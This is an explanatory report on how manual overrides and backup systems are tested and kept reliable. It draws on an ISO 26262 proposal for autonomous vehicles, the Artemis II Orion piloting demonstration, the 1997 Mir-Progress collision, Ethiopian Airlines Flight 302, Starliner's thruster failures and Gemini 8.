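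That rating has no clear meaning in a car without a driver. An engineer could mark every hazard C3, but then a car with an excellent backup would get the same rating as a car with none. In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (June 2026) propose instead to rate "transferability", which is how reliably the vehicle can hand control to its own fallback and reach a safe state in time. They pair it with a rating of how easily other road users can predict what the vehicle will do.

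For each kind of fault, the engineer would record:

- the time to detect the fault
- the time to start the fallback
- the time to reach the minimal risk condition
- the place where the vehicle stopped
- the share of attempts that succeeded, with its confidence interval

Shinde and colleagues do not accept a success rate as complete evidence unless it is reported with the test conditions, such as the type of road, the traffic at the time and the assumed fault-tolerant time interval.

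Their definition requires the vehicle to reach the safe state within the fault-tolerant time interval, but it must be applied carefully to moving vehicles. Without braking, the car in the stopping example would hit the lorry after 4 seconds. With braking, it takes 7.2 seconds to stop but never reaches the lorry, because slowing down pushes back the time of impact. It is more useful to compare the deadline with the time when braking starts, which the proposal also records.

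The results put the vehicle in one of four classes. In T0, a full backup takes over without interruption. In T1, the fallback is reduced but reliable, and typically reaches the shoulder. In T2, the fallback is uncertain and may only stop the vehicle in its lane. In T3, there is no usable fallback. Engineers then compare the class they designed for with the class the tests support. Suppose a manufacturer designs a lorry to reach the shoulder (T1), but on roads with a blocked shoulder it can only stop in its lane (T2). The manufacturer has to qualify its claim, do more tests or keep the lorry off those roads. If the gap is two classes or more, the claim is invalid for those conditions.

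The paper contains no experiments and leaves numerical pass marks to later calibration. Three of its six authors work for Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, but they report no results from Torc's lorries.

Gathering enough evidence may be the harder problem. Shinde and colleagues assign classes by the lower end of the confidence interval, so a small sample cannot support a high class. By the rule of three, 300 successes in a row support a success rate of at least 99%, for one kind of fault in one set of conditions. Testing six kinds of fault in ten sets of conditions would take 18,000 runs. At the 12 minutes per run that Yuan and Kurdahi assume, a single bench would have to run continuously for 150 days. Showing higher success rates would take far more runs, or indirect methods of estimating rare events.

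### What the tests can miss

Engineers can inject only the faults that somebody has thought of. The language models that Abboush and colleagues tried were good at choosing the relevant sensors, and the best scored 97.5% on a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly chosen sensors. But each model worked from written requirements and a list of five sensors, so it could not suggest a fault in a part missing from the list.

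Testing is particularly weak at covering combined failures. Under the UN regulation, the approval authority does not check how the system reacts when several units fail at the same time. The manufacturer therefore has to test cases such as a latent failure in the backup followed by a failure of the main computer on its own initiative. On Starliner's 2019 flight, a wrong mission clock coincided with an unreliable radio link. Tests that injected one of these problems at a time would not have shown their combined effect. A test of one car also cannot reproduce an outage that strands a whole fleet.

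Simulators can also be wrong about forces and delays. The car in the stopping example has a margin of 0.19 seconds, so it would pass in a simulator that omits a 0.2-second delay in the real brakes, but collide in reality. A 6% error in the braking force could have the same effect. Yuan and Kurdahi acknowledge that their model does not account for timing when it writes a test. Shinde and colleagues warn against using evidence from a simulator that shares its assumptions with the driving software, because both may be wrong in the same way.

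Regulation No. 157 requires manufacturers to compare their simulations with physical tests, and it doesn't accept simulation as a replacement for the prescribed track and road tests. The global rules of June 2026 depend more on the manufacturer's own argument. According to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the Canadian law firm Bennett Jones, they require an audited safety management system and a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. A late proposal, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to state the scope and limits of every simulation tool. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that, while the rules were still in draft, the co-chair of the group that wrote them said they relied less on strict test methods and pass marks. Manufacturers therefore have more say in which faults to inject,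 and assessors have to judge whether the list is long enough.

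## How do crews test manual control in flight, and what can go wrong in the test?

Spacecraft have no equivalent of the closed track where engineers can test a car's controls. Crews rehearse in simulators, but the first complete test of manual control takes place in orbit, often close to another vehicle. In April 2026, astronauts flew NASA's Orion capsule by hand to within about 9 metres of a spent rocket stage and backed away safely. In June 1997, a cosmonaut aboard the Russian space station Mir steered a cargo ship towards the station in a similar test, and the ship crashed into it. Both pilots judged distance mainly by eye, and both spacecraft had conventional automation.

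### Flying Orion by hand

Orion flies itself most of the time, but later crews will have to dock it with a lunar lander, and NASA wants them to be able to take over if something goes wrong. The Artemis II mission, which took four astronauts around the Moon and back, was the first chance to test how the capsule handles under manual control. The crew needed a target to fly towards, and according to NASASpaceflight's *NASA studying practice rendezvous options for Artemis 2 Orion* (2020), NASA considered small satellites and the rocket's upper stage, which it eventually chose.

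Orion's pilot uses two hand controllers. One turns the spacecraft, and the other moves it forwards, backwards, sideways, up or down. NASA explains that the flight software reads the pilot's command and determines which of 24 small thrusters to fire and when, so the controllers are by-wire, with no direct connection to the thrusters. The crew also has backup switches for steering if a display or hand controller fails.

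The flight plan in Local 10's *NASA shares Artemis II moon flyby mission overview* (2026) allowed 71 minutes for the test, starting when Orion separated from the stage 3 hours and 24 minutes after launch. NASA planned for the automation to turn Orion to face the stage and stop it about 300 feet (90 metres) away. The astronauts would then take control and make very small movements to check that the craft responded as expected.

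Next the crew flew slowly towards a two-foot target inside the top of the stage, using a camera in the docking hatch to line up. They stopped about 30 feet (9 metres) away to try fine adjustments, then backed off while the stage turned for protection from heat and cold. They followed it round and approached a second target on its side. The automation then took over again and flew Orion away. Astronomy's *Artemis Orion spacecraft passes docking demo with flying colors* (2026) describes the same sequence in the actual flight.

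The crew had no radar or other digital ranging system to measure the distance to the stage. The pilot, Victor Glover, said all four astronauts helped judge it by looking through the window and at the camera displays (David, 2026, *Artemis II pilot thanks NASA for letting him fly Orion by hand*). Orion also had no docking lights, so the crew depended on sunlight. Before launch, engineers had measured the exact position of a target with a laser and checked that the crew could see it in different lighting (United Launch Alliance, 2023, *ICPS-2*).

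NASA's *Artemis II Flight Update* reports that the crew completed the demonstration, and the only fault it mentions is a warning light on the toilet. It gives no closing speeds, abort limits or formal handling ratings. Glover gave more detail during the flight, saying that Orion responded quickly when he pitched the nose up or down or turned it left or right, but rolled "very, very slow". He also found small sideways and forward movements precise and the ride quieter than in the simulator.

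Two other astronauts, Christina Koch and Jeremy Hansen, took turns at the controls for 41 minutes on 4 April. According to Starlust's *Artemis II astronauts Christina Koch and Jeremy Hansen complete manual piloting demo* (2026), they tried two thruster modes, one with six degrees of freedom and one with three. The stage was gone by then, so they tested steering but not an approach to it.

### What the demonstration proved, and what Artemis III has to test

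Two good approaches are too few to show how reliable manual control is, but the demonstration helps check the simulator. NASA's docking manager for Orion, Brian Anderson, said before the flight that there are always differences between a ground simulation and the real spacecraft. If Orion responds in orbit as it does in the simulator, NASA can put more trust in the many approaches crews fly on the ground, including those with failures too risky to try in space. If the simulator rolls faster than the real craft, for example, astronauts are practising with the wrong timing.

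Orion did not touch the stage, so the flight did not test contact or the latches that hold two docked craft together. The capsule flew without the docking module that will change its weight and balance on later missions. The crew also started close to the stage and did not have to find it from far away. The published plan did not include deliberately disabling a thruster, display or hand controller, or trying the backup switches. The test therefore showed that trained astronauts can fly a fully working Orion near another object, but they would have to do more if the automation failed during a docking.

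Artemis III is due to fill some of these gaps in mid-2027. NASA's Lori Glaze told David that the crew will dock in Earth orbit with demonstration versions of one or both of the lunar landers that SpaceX and Blue Origin are building. She said these versions will have the same docking systems as the landers for the Moon. Engineers have also ground-tested a laser-based distance sensor for Orion. Lockheed Martin's *Docking Orion* explains that such a sensor typically covers a narrower area at close range, so it becomes more sensitive to misalignment just before docking.

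### A cheaper way to dock with Mir

Progress cargo ships normally docked with Mir automatically, guided by a radar system called Kurs. After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia had to buy Kurs from Ukraine, and each set was lost when its Progress burned up in the atmosphere at the end of its mission. Russia wanted to rely on a manual system, Toru, instead. According to *Collision in Space*, an analysis from a NASA laboratory that studied how people use displays, Russia was trying to avoid a 400% increase in the cost of Kurs.

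Toru let a cosmonaut on Mir steer an approaching Progress with hand controllers. A radio link carried his commands to the ship's thrusters, and a television camera on the ship sent back a picture of the station. The system had worked before when the cosmonaut took over within 200 metres of Mir. Flight rules normally required a Progress to break off its approach if Kurs failed more than 1 kilometre away.

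In early March 1997, ground controllers tried to extend Toru's range. They had Mir's commander, Vasili Tsibliyev, take control of Progress M-33 at 8 kilometres, the greatest distance at which the television system worked. The main command link failed and the crew switched to a backup, but no picture appeared on Tsibliyev's screen. He abandoned the docking and steered the ship clear with the help of crew members who could see it through the windows. They guessed it had missed the station by 30 to 200 metres.

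Controllers thought the video picture might have been lost because somebody had set up the equipment wrongly or because the Kurs radar had interfered with the signal. They switched the radar off for the next attempt, with Progress M-34, but Kurs also measured the ship's distance and approach speed. Without it, according to NASA's *Collision and Recovery*, the only direct measurements would come from the two other crew members, Aleksandr Lazutkin and the American Michael Foale, who were to stand at the windows with handheld lasers.

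### The approach on 25 June 1997

Tsibliyev had last practised on a Toru simulator four months earlier, before his launch, and Mir had no simulator on board. In those four months he had rested for only two days, while the crew dealt with a fire, coolant leaks and power failures. He had also gently bumped a Soyuz capsule into Mir in 1994, although *Collision in Space* describes him as one of the best Toru operators.

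He took control of the Progress at 6 kilometres, when it was closing at about 6.5 metres per second instead of the planned 5. Controllers had aimed it at a point a kilometre behind the station to improve the safety margin, and he had little recent practice with that kind of approach. They had also told him to save fuel for an inspection flight around Mir, which gave him a reason to brake less.

The picture on his screen was a poor substitute for the radar. An object's image doubles in size when its distance halves, so at long range the image grows slowly. At 6.5 metres per second, the ship covered 390 metres in the first minute, and the image of Mir grew by about 7%. At the planned speed, it would have grown by about 5%. Tsibliyev had to notice that difference on a low-contrast screen, with clouds moving behind the station. Lazutkin and Foale could not help because they could not see the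 Progress through the windows when the measurements were due.

The ship covered the 6 kilometres in about 16 minutes, an average of roughly 6 metres per second, so it can't have slowed much before the end. About a minute before the collision, when the ship was about 250 metres away, Tsibliyev realised it was moving too fast. He braked continuously and tried to steer it past the station, but it struck at about 3 metres per second.

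These figures allow a rough estimate of how late he was. The ship covered 250 metres in 60 seconds, an average of 4.2 metres per second. If it slowed steadily to 3 metres per second, it must have started at about 5.3 and lost about 0.04 metres per second every second. At that rate it needed about 360 metres to stop. If the last stretch took 50 or 70 seconds instead of 60, the stopping distance would have been about 310 or 530 metres. On all three estimates, the ship could not have stopped within 250 metres.

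### Damage to the station and its fallbacks

The Progress hit a solar array and then the hull of Spektr, one of Mir's modules, and air began to escape. According to *Collision in Space*, the crew had about 28 minutes before they would have to abandon the station. Lazutkin had seen the impact through a window, so the crew knew which module to close off.

Foale and Lazutkin could not shut the hatch at first because cables and tubes ran through it. They pulled out or cut the cables, then lost about a minute trying to free a hatch cover that somebody had tied out of the way. A thinner cover sealed the opening about 11 minutes after the collision. Everyday work on the station had left the hatch, a standby part, unready for use.

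Some of the cables had carried power from Spektr's solar arrays. The *International Space Station Phase 1 Program Joint Final Report* (1999), by the American and Russian experts of the Stafford Task Force–Utkin Advisory Expert Council Joint Commission, says the station lost nearly 35% of its power. SpaceNews' *A frightening moment in the history of manned spaceflight occurred* says it lost about half. The station was also tumbling, its remaining arrays no longer faced the sun, and the crew spent about a day and a half without normal power.

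Three weeks later, Lazutkin disconnected a power cable by mistake, and the station went dark again. The crew then discovered that they could not switch on the Soyuz, their escape capsule, unless Mir had power. Lazutkin had told Foale to get into that capsule on the day of the collision. Losing power on Mir could disable both the station and the capsule, a common-cause failure that would matter when the crew needed to escape.

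### Was it the pilot or the test?

Energia, the company that ran Mir, mainly blamed the commander, Tsibliyev. At a review that September, Energia official Valery Ryumin said that Tsibliyev had braked too late and failed to stop the ship's sideways drift (Cowing, 1997, *Valery Ryumin's comments at the STS-86 FRR (Flight Readiness Review)*). Ryumin also said that at 400 metres, when the ship was already moving too fast, Tsibliyev had continued the approach instead of making it safe.

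*Collision in Space* partly supports this. Simulations after the crash showed that the Progress would have missed the station in many cases, even if Tsibliyev had made no final manoeuvre. But the paper also lists as immediate causes that the starting speed was too high and that this was recognised late. Tsibliyev had not chosen the starting speed, and he had to do the test without the instrument that would have shown it.

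After the accident, other cosmonauts tried similar approaches in a simulator. Some missed the docking target and others hit the station, and the only one who braked successfully had partly ignored the instructions. Many of these simulations made the Progress harder to control by giving it an unrealistically shifted centre of mass, which weakens the evidence against the procedure.

Ryumin defended holding the test, saying Tsibliyev had done well in simulations with similar starting conditions. But he conceded that Energia should have set more limits and that it had been wrong to leave the flight engineer, Lazutkin, out of the operation. According to NASA's history, however, Lazutkin's job was to measure distance from a window, so Ryumin may have meant that Lazutkin had no part in the piloting.

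In an October 1994 memo, reproduced in *Oberg 1994 Memo Warns NASA of Mir Collision/Depressurization Hazard*, a NASA employee had already questioned how Russian engineers assessed the danger of a collision during docking.

### Rules for a safer test

| | Progress M-34, June 1997 | Orion, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Space station with three people aboard | Empty rocket stage |
| Where the pilot took over | 6 km away, already closing | 90 m away, at a standstill |
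| Closing speed | Planned 5 m/s, actual 6.5 m/s at takeover | "Very slowly" in NASA's plan, with no figure |
| Range information | Television image; lasers that the crew could not use in time | Window, cameras and known targets |
| Practice | Simulator four months earlier | Simulator before launch, about three hours into the flight |
| Limits | Too few, as Energia later admitted | Planned stops at 90 m and 9 m; no speed limit in the published plan |
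| Automation | Radar guidance switched off | Flew the departure; no automatic abort in the published plan |

The two tests differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot alone show which difference mattered most. But the investigations and the arithmetic of the approach support some practical rules.

Each test should go only slightly beyond what has already worked. Toru had worked from 200 metres, but the March test started from 40 times that distance. After the near miss, controllers still started the second attempt from 30 times that distance, and they took away the radar, which made it harder than the first in one respect. Orion's crew began at a standstill and made tiny movements before approaching anything.

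The pilot needs a way to measure whatever could cause an accident. In September 1997, the Joint Commission recommended that crews not attempt this kind of remote-controlled approach again in normal operations without range and closing-speed data and adequate simulator training. Orion's crew had no such data either, but they were close enough for eyesight to help. The target's image grew by an eighth when Orion moved from 9 metres to 8, whereas the Progress, at 6 kilometres, had to travel about 670 metres to produce the same change.

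Low speed also gives people time to correct a mistake. Under an American rule of thumb, a spacecraft should cover no more than 0.1% of the remaining distance each second, which allows 6 metres per second at 6 kilometres but only 0.25 at 250 metres. The Progress was only slightly over the limit when Tsibliyev took control, but on the estimate above it was about 20 times over when he began to brake. *Collision in Space* calls the rule very conservative and suggests that trained operators can handle faster approaches. Orion's crew may have exceeded it too, since a single approach from 90 metres to 9 would take 38 minutes at the limit. But even at three times the limit, Orion would have been more than five minutes from contact at its closest point.

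Abort limits should be numbers that the crew can measure, and somebody other than the pilot should watch them. For example, controllers could have required Tsibliyev to abort the approach if the Progress was moving faster than 3 metres per second at a range of 1 kilometre. From that speed, it could have stopped within about 280 metres, even on the most pessimistic of the three braking estimates. But the limit would have been useless without range data, because nobody would have known that the ship had exceeded it. During the Orion test, mission controllers monitored the spacecraft while the astronauts flew it, according to a NASA photo caption (2026).

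The main system should stay available while people test its backup. On Mir, this conflicted with the need for a clear television picture, because controllers suspected that the radar was causing interference. They might have been able to check this by switching the radar on and off while the Progress was at a safe distance and nobody was trying to dock it. NASA's *Mir-Progress Collision* draws a similar lesson, that engineers should analyse the new ways a new system can fail and prepare backup plans for them.

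The crew also has to be rested and free to stop the test. Russian cosmonauts earned bonuses for completing planned activities, and Tsibliyev had already failed to dock one Progress. Before Artemis II, Anderson said the mission would continue even if the crew could not complete every part of the demonstration. Starlust's *Artemis II mission update* reports that managers later cancelled a third manual piloting session, planned for 8 April, to make room for a propulsion test.

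## What happens when a backup fails in the emergency that calls for it?

In March 2019, two Ethiopian Airlines pilots switched off the electric motor that was tipping their Boeing 737 MAX towards the ground, but then could not turn the hand wheel meant to replace it. In June 2024, two astronauts took manual control of Starliner near the International Space Station after several of its thrusters had failed. The crew of Gemini 8 escaped a violent spin in 1966 because their capsule carried a second set of thrusters. All three vehicles had conventional automation, but a trained network would have had to act through the same kinds of motors and thrusters.

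### Ethiopian Airlines 302: the motor stopped, but the wheel would not turn

The tail of a 737 has a small horizontal wing, the stabiliser, which tilts as a whole to set the aircraft's balance, or trim. An electric motor normally drives the screw that tilts it. The pilots control the motor with thumb switches, but the autopilot and a program called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) can also control it. Each pilot can also turn the screw by hand, using a wheel beside the seat that is connected to the screw by cables. The elevator, a hinged flap behind the stabiliser, moves when the pilots push or pull the control column.

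MCAS lowered the nose when the wing met the air at too steep an angle, and in 2019 it relied on a single angle sensor. Seconds after Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right sensor showed about 15. The captain's control column began to shake, which is a stall warning, and kept shaking almost to the end of the flight.

The times and settings below come from the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). A lower stabiliser setting pushes the nose down, and 4 units is neutral.

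| Time (UTC) | Event | Stabiliser afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 5:39:56 | Autopilot disconnects | 4.6 units |
| 5:40:00 | MCAS trims nose-down for 9 seconds | 2.1 |
| 5:40:14 | Captain trims nose-up for 2 seconds | 2.3 |
| 5:40:22 | MCAS trims nose-down again, and the captain trims against it for 9 seconds | 2.3 |
| 5:40:38 | Crew switch off the electric trim | 2.3 |
| 5:40:43 | MCAS commands nose-down trim a third time | No movement |
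| 5:41:49 | First officer tries the hand wheel | "It is not working" |
| 5:43:11 | Thumb-switch inputs show that the power is back on | 2.3 |
| 5:43:21 | MCAS trims nose-down for 5 seconds | 1.0 |

The first steps of the override worked. Thirty-five seconds after MCAS first acted, the first officer suggested switching off the trim, the captain agreed, and the switches cut power to the trim motor. But the stabiliser stayed in the wrong position, and for the next two and a half minutes the pilots had to pull on the column with an average force of 94 pounds (about 43 kilograms). The captain then said that the pull was not enough, and the crew turned the power back on. Both the pilots' thumb switches and MCAS could then move the stabiliser again.

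The plane's nose went from half a degree above the horizon to nearly 8 degrees below it in 3.5 seconds. The recordings stop 23 seconds after the last MCAS command began, and all 157 people on board died in the crash.

### Why the wheel was so heavy

A wheel that works through cables can serve as a backup without electricity or software, but the pilot has to overcome the force of the air on the tail by hand. The crew were pulling the column to hold the nose up, which raised the elevator. Air pressing down on a raised elevator tends to tilt the stabiliser further nose-down, and the first officer had to turn the wheel to move it the other way. Easing off the column would have made the wheel easier to turn, but the nose would have dropped, and the aircraft was only about 3,000 feet (900 metres) above the airfield.

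High speed added to the load, which rises with the square of the airspeed. The crew had selected 238 knots (441 km/h). With the engines still at take-off thrust, the aircraft passed its maximum operating speed of 340 knots and later reached about 367 knots (680 km/h). For the same tail angles, the load at 367 knots is 2.4 times the load at 238 knots.

The failed sensor contributed to that speed. Its false reading corrupted the airspeed calculation on the captain's side, and because the two sides' readings no longer matched, the automatic throttle stopped receiving valid commands. It stayed at take-off thrust without an explicit alert. A single fault created the need for the hand wheel and helped make it too heavy to turn. Checking only whether the wheel shared wiring or software with MCAS would have missed this problem.

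The cutout switches also limited the crew's options. Earlier 737s had separate cutout switches for the automatic trim and the pilots' electric trim, but on the MAX either switch cut off both. With the older arrangement, the crew could probably have stopped MCAS and still trimmed with the thumb switches, so they would not have needed the manual trim wheel.

### What the tests had left out

During certification, Boeing had pilots respond to unwanted MCAS commands in a simulator, but it did not include the stick shaker and conflicting readings that a failed sensor would also produce. Airlines' training simulators did not reproduce how much force the manual trim wheel needs at high speed with the stabiliser far out of position, so a pilot who had practised manual trim in them could have misjudged the effort. Boeing corrected the simulator software in 2019.

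A 737 MAX operated by Lion Air had crashed in October 2018 after similar MCAS commands, and the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual. Ethiopian Airlines did so that November. The captain's last simulator check had been on 1 October, so he had not been checked on the new instructions. Clifford Law Offices, which blames Boeing and the FAA for the Ethiopian Airlines crash, argues that the instructions should have warned pilots that high speed could make manual trim impossible. The firm says Boeing's own training manual shows that the company knew this.

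The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts once instead of repeatedly, and it can tilt the stabiliser only as far as the pilots can counter by pulling back on the column. The revised checklist explains that slowing down makes the hand wheel easier to turn and that two pilots can turn it together. Pilots must also practise manual trim in a simulator. Boeing kept the hand wheel, so the changes mainly reduce the chance that a crew will need it at high speed.

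### Could the pilots have saved the aircraft?

The Ethiopian investigators named the repeated MCAS commands as the probable cause. According to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023), they blamed only Boeing, and American and French investigators both criticised the report. In *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, the French bureau (BEA), which had read out the flight recorders, accepts the findings about MCAS but adds that the crew's actions contributed, especially before MCAS first acted.

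The French argument concerns how fast the plane was flying when the crew reached for the wheel. The stick shaker and a message about conflicting airspeeds each called for a checklist, and both checklists tell the pilots to disconnect the automatic throttle. The airspeed checklist also tells them to reduce the engines to 80% fan speed. The engines were running at about 94%, so a crew that followed this checklist would have been flying more slowly when they reached for the wheel. Instead, the captain tried three times to engage the autopilot. BEA thinks the pilots probably never saw the airspeed message.

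It also says that the captain made too little use of the thumb switches. His nine-second input cancelled the second MCAS command, but nobody had reversed the first. That input moved the stabiliser at about 0.2 units a second, judging by how fast MCAS moves it. About 12 more seconds of trimming would have brought the stabiliser back to 4.6 units, and the crew could then have switched off the power without a heavy load on the column or the wheel. Pilots who tried the scenario in Boeing's engineering simulator said it felt instinctive to keep trimming until the load was gone. They may have found it easier because they knew they were in a test.

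The captain of Flight 302 stopped trimming when the ground-proximity warnings stopped. About a second later, the crew cut power to the stabiliser trim, as the instructions for a runaway stabiliser required. The first officer had 361 flying hours. The airline had distributed the new information about MCAS through a document system called Logipad. According to the French bureau, Logipad could not show whether pilots had read and understood the information.

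The two views can be reconciled. The trim wheel would have been easier to turn if the aircraft had been slower and better trimmed, but MCAS would still have put the crew in danger. The French criticism also shows how hard the backup was to use. Before they could turn the wheel, the crew had to control their speed and trim with the motor while the stick shaker was running and the captain's instruments were wrong. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond correctly, based on simulations that left out most of what this crew faced.

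### Starliner: manual control through the same thrusters

Starliner was supposed to dock by itself on its first flight with astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams. As it approached the station, five thrusters failed in the service module, the section behind the crew cabin. The Space Review's *We failed them*, which quotes at length from NASA's 312-page investigation report, says the capsule lost full control in "six degrees of freedom", meaning three directions of movement and three of rotation. It could no longer move forward, and the crew and computers had only weak control over pitch and yaw.

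The crew flew by hand while ground teams looked for a way to restore the thrusters, according to New Space Economy. Alerts had shown which thrusters had failed, and the astronauts had working controls. But a hand controller replaces only the automated steering, and the spacecraft still needs its thrusters to move. With the forward ones gone, neither the computers nor the astronauts could have docked.

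NASA's investigators supported the decision to stay, because backing away for another attempt or returning to Earth immediately could have worsened the thruster problems and put the crew at greater risk. The automation, the manual override and the escape route all depended on the same group of thrusters.

Ground controllers recovered four of the five by test-firing them one at a time. This amounted to a proof test during the emergency, and it worked because the faults were reversible and the capsule could wait near the station. Flight 302 lasted six minutes from take-off to impact, which left no time for anything similar.

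### The warnings before the flight

Qualification is the testing that shows a part will work across the temperatures, loads and firing patterns it will meet in flight. Before Starliner's first flight in 2019, tests had shown that heat around the thrusters could exceed the temperatures they were qualified for. Thrusters then failed on both of the capsule's uncrewed flights, in 2019 and 2022. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that the investigations into those flights often ended before finding the direct cause. Engineers instead applied a fix or accepted the failure as unexplained.

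NASA then agreed to fly astronauts without resolving the heat problem. Spare thrusters give much less protection when the same heat can reach several of them. The common-cause formula represents this kind of shared risk as β.

Heat may not be the whole explanation. When NASA released the report in February 2026, Isaacman said the root cause was still unknown (Central Florida Public Media, 2026). He also said NASA would not fly another crew on Starliner until engineers had understood and corrected the technical causes and fully qualified the propulsion system.

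Another weakness appeared when NASA brought the capsule back empty in September 2024. A thruster failed in the crew module, the part that re-enters the atmosphere, leaving only one to control movement around one axis. The investigators concluded that if that thruster had also failed, a crew on board would have died. The capsule landed safely, but that is little evidence of how much margin it had left.

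New Space Economy also reports that Starliner's propulsion system could not tolerate two faults during the burns that bring the spacecraft out of orbit, although NASA required it to. The flaw dated from early in the design, and nobody had discovered it.

### Why NASA called it a Type A mishap

NASA has classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, although nobody was hurt and the capsule docked. It cited the loss of manoeuvrability near the station and the financial damage. The category covers damage above $2 million and unexpected departures from controlled flight, as well as disasters such as the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia.

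The formal classification came 20 months after the docking. NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel said that not having one during the flight had confused decisions about how to bring the crew home. The investigators also wanted the case in NASA's mishap database, where engineers on later projects could find it. Without that record, those engineers could see a successful docking and miss that the backup had barely worked.

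Some of the people investigators interviewed felt they had to prove Starliner unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. The burden of proof matters especially for a standby function, because most flights never use it and engineers may have no failure to point to even if it doesn't work.

### Gemini 8: a separate set of thrusters

On 16 March 1966, Neil Armstrong and David Scott docked their Gemini capsule with an uncrewed target craft, the Agena, and the joined vehicles then began to roll. Armstrong stopped the roll with the capsule's main thrusters, but it started again immediately. The crew, who were out of radio contact with the ground, suspected the Agena. NASA says Scott turned its switches off and on without effect. Armstrong had noticed that the capsule's main thrusters had less than 30% of their propellant left, a sign that the fault might be in the capsule.

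The astronauts undocked from the Agena, and without its mass the capsule spun faster, approaching one turn per second. One of the capsule's own thrusters had been firing continuously, which NASA's *Gemini Program Mission Report Gemini VIII* attributes to an electrical short in the control system. The astronauts were in danger of losing consciousness. According to Smithsonian Magazine (2021), they had no way to turn off individual thrusters, so Armstrong shut down the whole main thruster system. He then stopped the spin with the re-entry thrusters, which formed two rings around the nose.

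Armstrong had to shut down the main system before the other thrusters could stop the spin for good, because the stuck thruster would have kept pushing. But he didn't need to know which thruster had failed or why. The crew's first diagnosis was wrong, and the override still worked once they accepted that the fault was in their own capsule. On Starliner, by contrast, ground teams had to restore particular thrusters before the spacecraft could dock.

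### What independence cost and what it bought

The separate re-entry thrusters saved the crew by stopping the spin, but according to NASA this used 75% of the propellant meant for controlling the capsule during re-entry. If it had used a third more, none would have been left. Mission rules required the crew to come home immediately, so a flight planned for three days ended on its seventh orbit.

Gemini 8 had to carry its re-entry thrusters anyway, so using them as an emergency backup added little weight, while a dedicated backup would have added more. Designers who rely on one system both as a backup and for a later phase have to check that it can do both jobs on the same flight. Gemini 8's thrusters did both, but the crew had only a quarter of the propellant left for re-entry.

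The 737's hand wheel was more independent than Gemini's thrusters in one respect, because it didn't need power or software. But it still had to move the stabiliser against the force of the air. A backup can be too weak to work even if it doesn't depend on any wire or computer that might fail.

Starliner's astronauts returned in March 2025 on a Crew Dragon, an independent backup that a different company, SpaceX, had designed and built. Their test flight, planned for 8 to 14 days, had turned into a stay of about nine months, but they did not have to rely on Starliner's thrusters for re-entry. NASA had paid two companies partly to have this kind of choice. Yet Aerospace America reports that the wish to keep two providers at times overrode concerns about Starliner's technical problems. To keep a second provider, NASA accepted a capsule whose backup systems it had not properly tested.

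### Tests that could have exposed the weaknesses

For the 737, engineers could have put the hand wheel on a rig that reproduced the air load above 340 knots, with the stabiliser at about 2 units and the column pulled back. Pilots of ordinary strength would then have tried to turn it, alone and then in pairs, while the engineers recorded the force and the time. A wheel that turns freely on a parked aircraft would pass an ordinary functional check but could still fail this test. The test was feasible, but it is an inference that it would have revealed the problem before the crash. After the accident, the Ethiopian investigation included simulator measurements of the wheel forces and an evaluation of the wheel on a flight-control test rig.

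A second test would have fed a false reading into one angle sensor in a full simulator and let all the consequences follow, including the stick shaker, the wrong airspeeds and the stuck throttle. Crews would have had to recover the aircraft without knowing what was coming. This test would have shown how speed, trim and the wheel interact, though this is again an inference. Testing only an unwanted MCAS command could not have shown that interaction, because the throttle would have behaved normally.

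The investigators' findings on Starliner suggest that Boeing should have test-fired the thrusters in conditions at least as hot as those of a real approach, with neighbouring thrusters also firing, and that NASA should have withheld approval until they passed. By inference, the test should also have used the firing pattern of an astronaut flying by hand, which may heat the thrusters differently from the computer's pattern. Engineers could also have disabled several neighbouring thrusters at once in a simulator to find out which combinations would leave neither the computers nor the crew able to move the spacecraft forward. But the 2019 and 2022 flights had already exposed part of the weakness, so another test would have helped only if managers had been willing to delay the crewed flight because of it.

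For Gemini 8, a bench test could have shorted each thruster's wiring in turn to see whether any valve opened and stayed open. A simulator session could then have given the crew a stuck thruster while they were docked and out of radio contact, when either spacecraft might be at fault. The session would have measured how long the crew took to suspect their own capsule and how much re-entry propellant remained once they had stopped the spin. Both suggestions are inferences.

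## How is an override kept proven after deployment?

An override that passes every test at delivery can fail two years later, even if those tests were sound. Seals harden and batteries lose capacity. A mechanic may reconnect a valve backwards during a repair. A software update can change how the automation gives up control, and the crew who practised the takeover move to other ships.

A passing test result can also stop being valid when nothing on the vehicle has changed. Suppose the officers of a cargo ship need 45 seconds to notice a steering fault, take manual control and get the rudder moving. At 12 knots (6.2 m/s), the ship covers about 280 metres in that time. This is usually harmless in the open sea, but if the owner moves the ship to a route through a channel where the bank is sometimes only 250 metres ahead, the same crew with the same equipment could be too late. Slowing to 8 knots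 might not be enough, because the ship would still cover about 185 metres, leaving 65 metres for the turn.

### What each check can find

The easiest check is the self-test a computer runs at start-up, which takes seconds and can find broken wires, dead sensors and corrupted memory but rarely moves heavy parts. Before departure, a person can move the control through its full range and watch whether the rudder or wheels follow. A periodic proof test puts the standby part under a realistic load or cuts off its normal power, and the operator can calculate the interval between tests from the part's failure rate. In a full drill, the people on duty carry out the whole takeover, from the first alarm to the vehicle's response. After a software update, engineers repeat earlier tests and compare the results.

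| Failure | Check that can find it | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Broken wire or dead sensor | Self-test at start-up | A motor that has power but is jammed |
| Jammed actuator | Full movement before departure | Weakness that appears only under a heavy load |
| Weak actuator | Proof test under load | A fault that begins the next day |
| Worn-out battery or overheating generator | Long run on the backup supply | A switch that fails to connect the supply in a real power cut |
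| Display that shows the wrong position | Comparison with the part itself | A wrong mode label on the same display |
| Locked door, bad telephone line or unpractised crew | Full drill | Slower reactions when nobody expects a fault |
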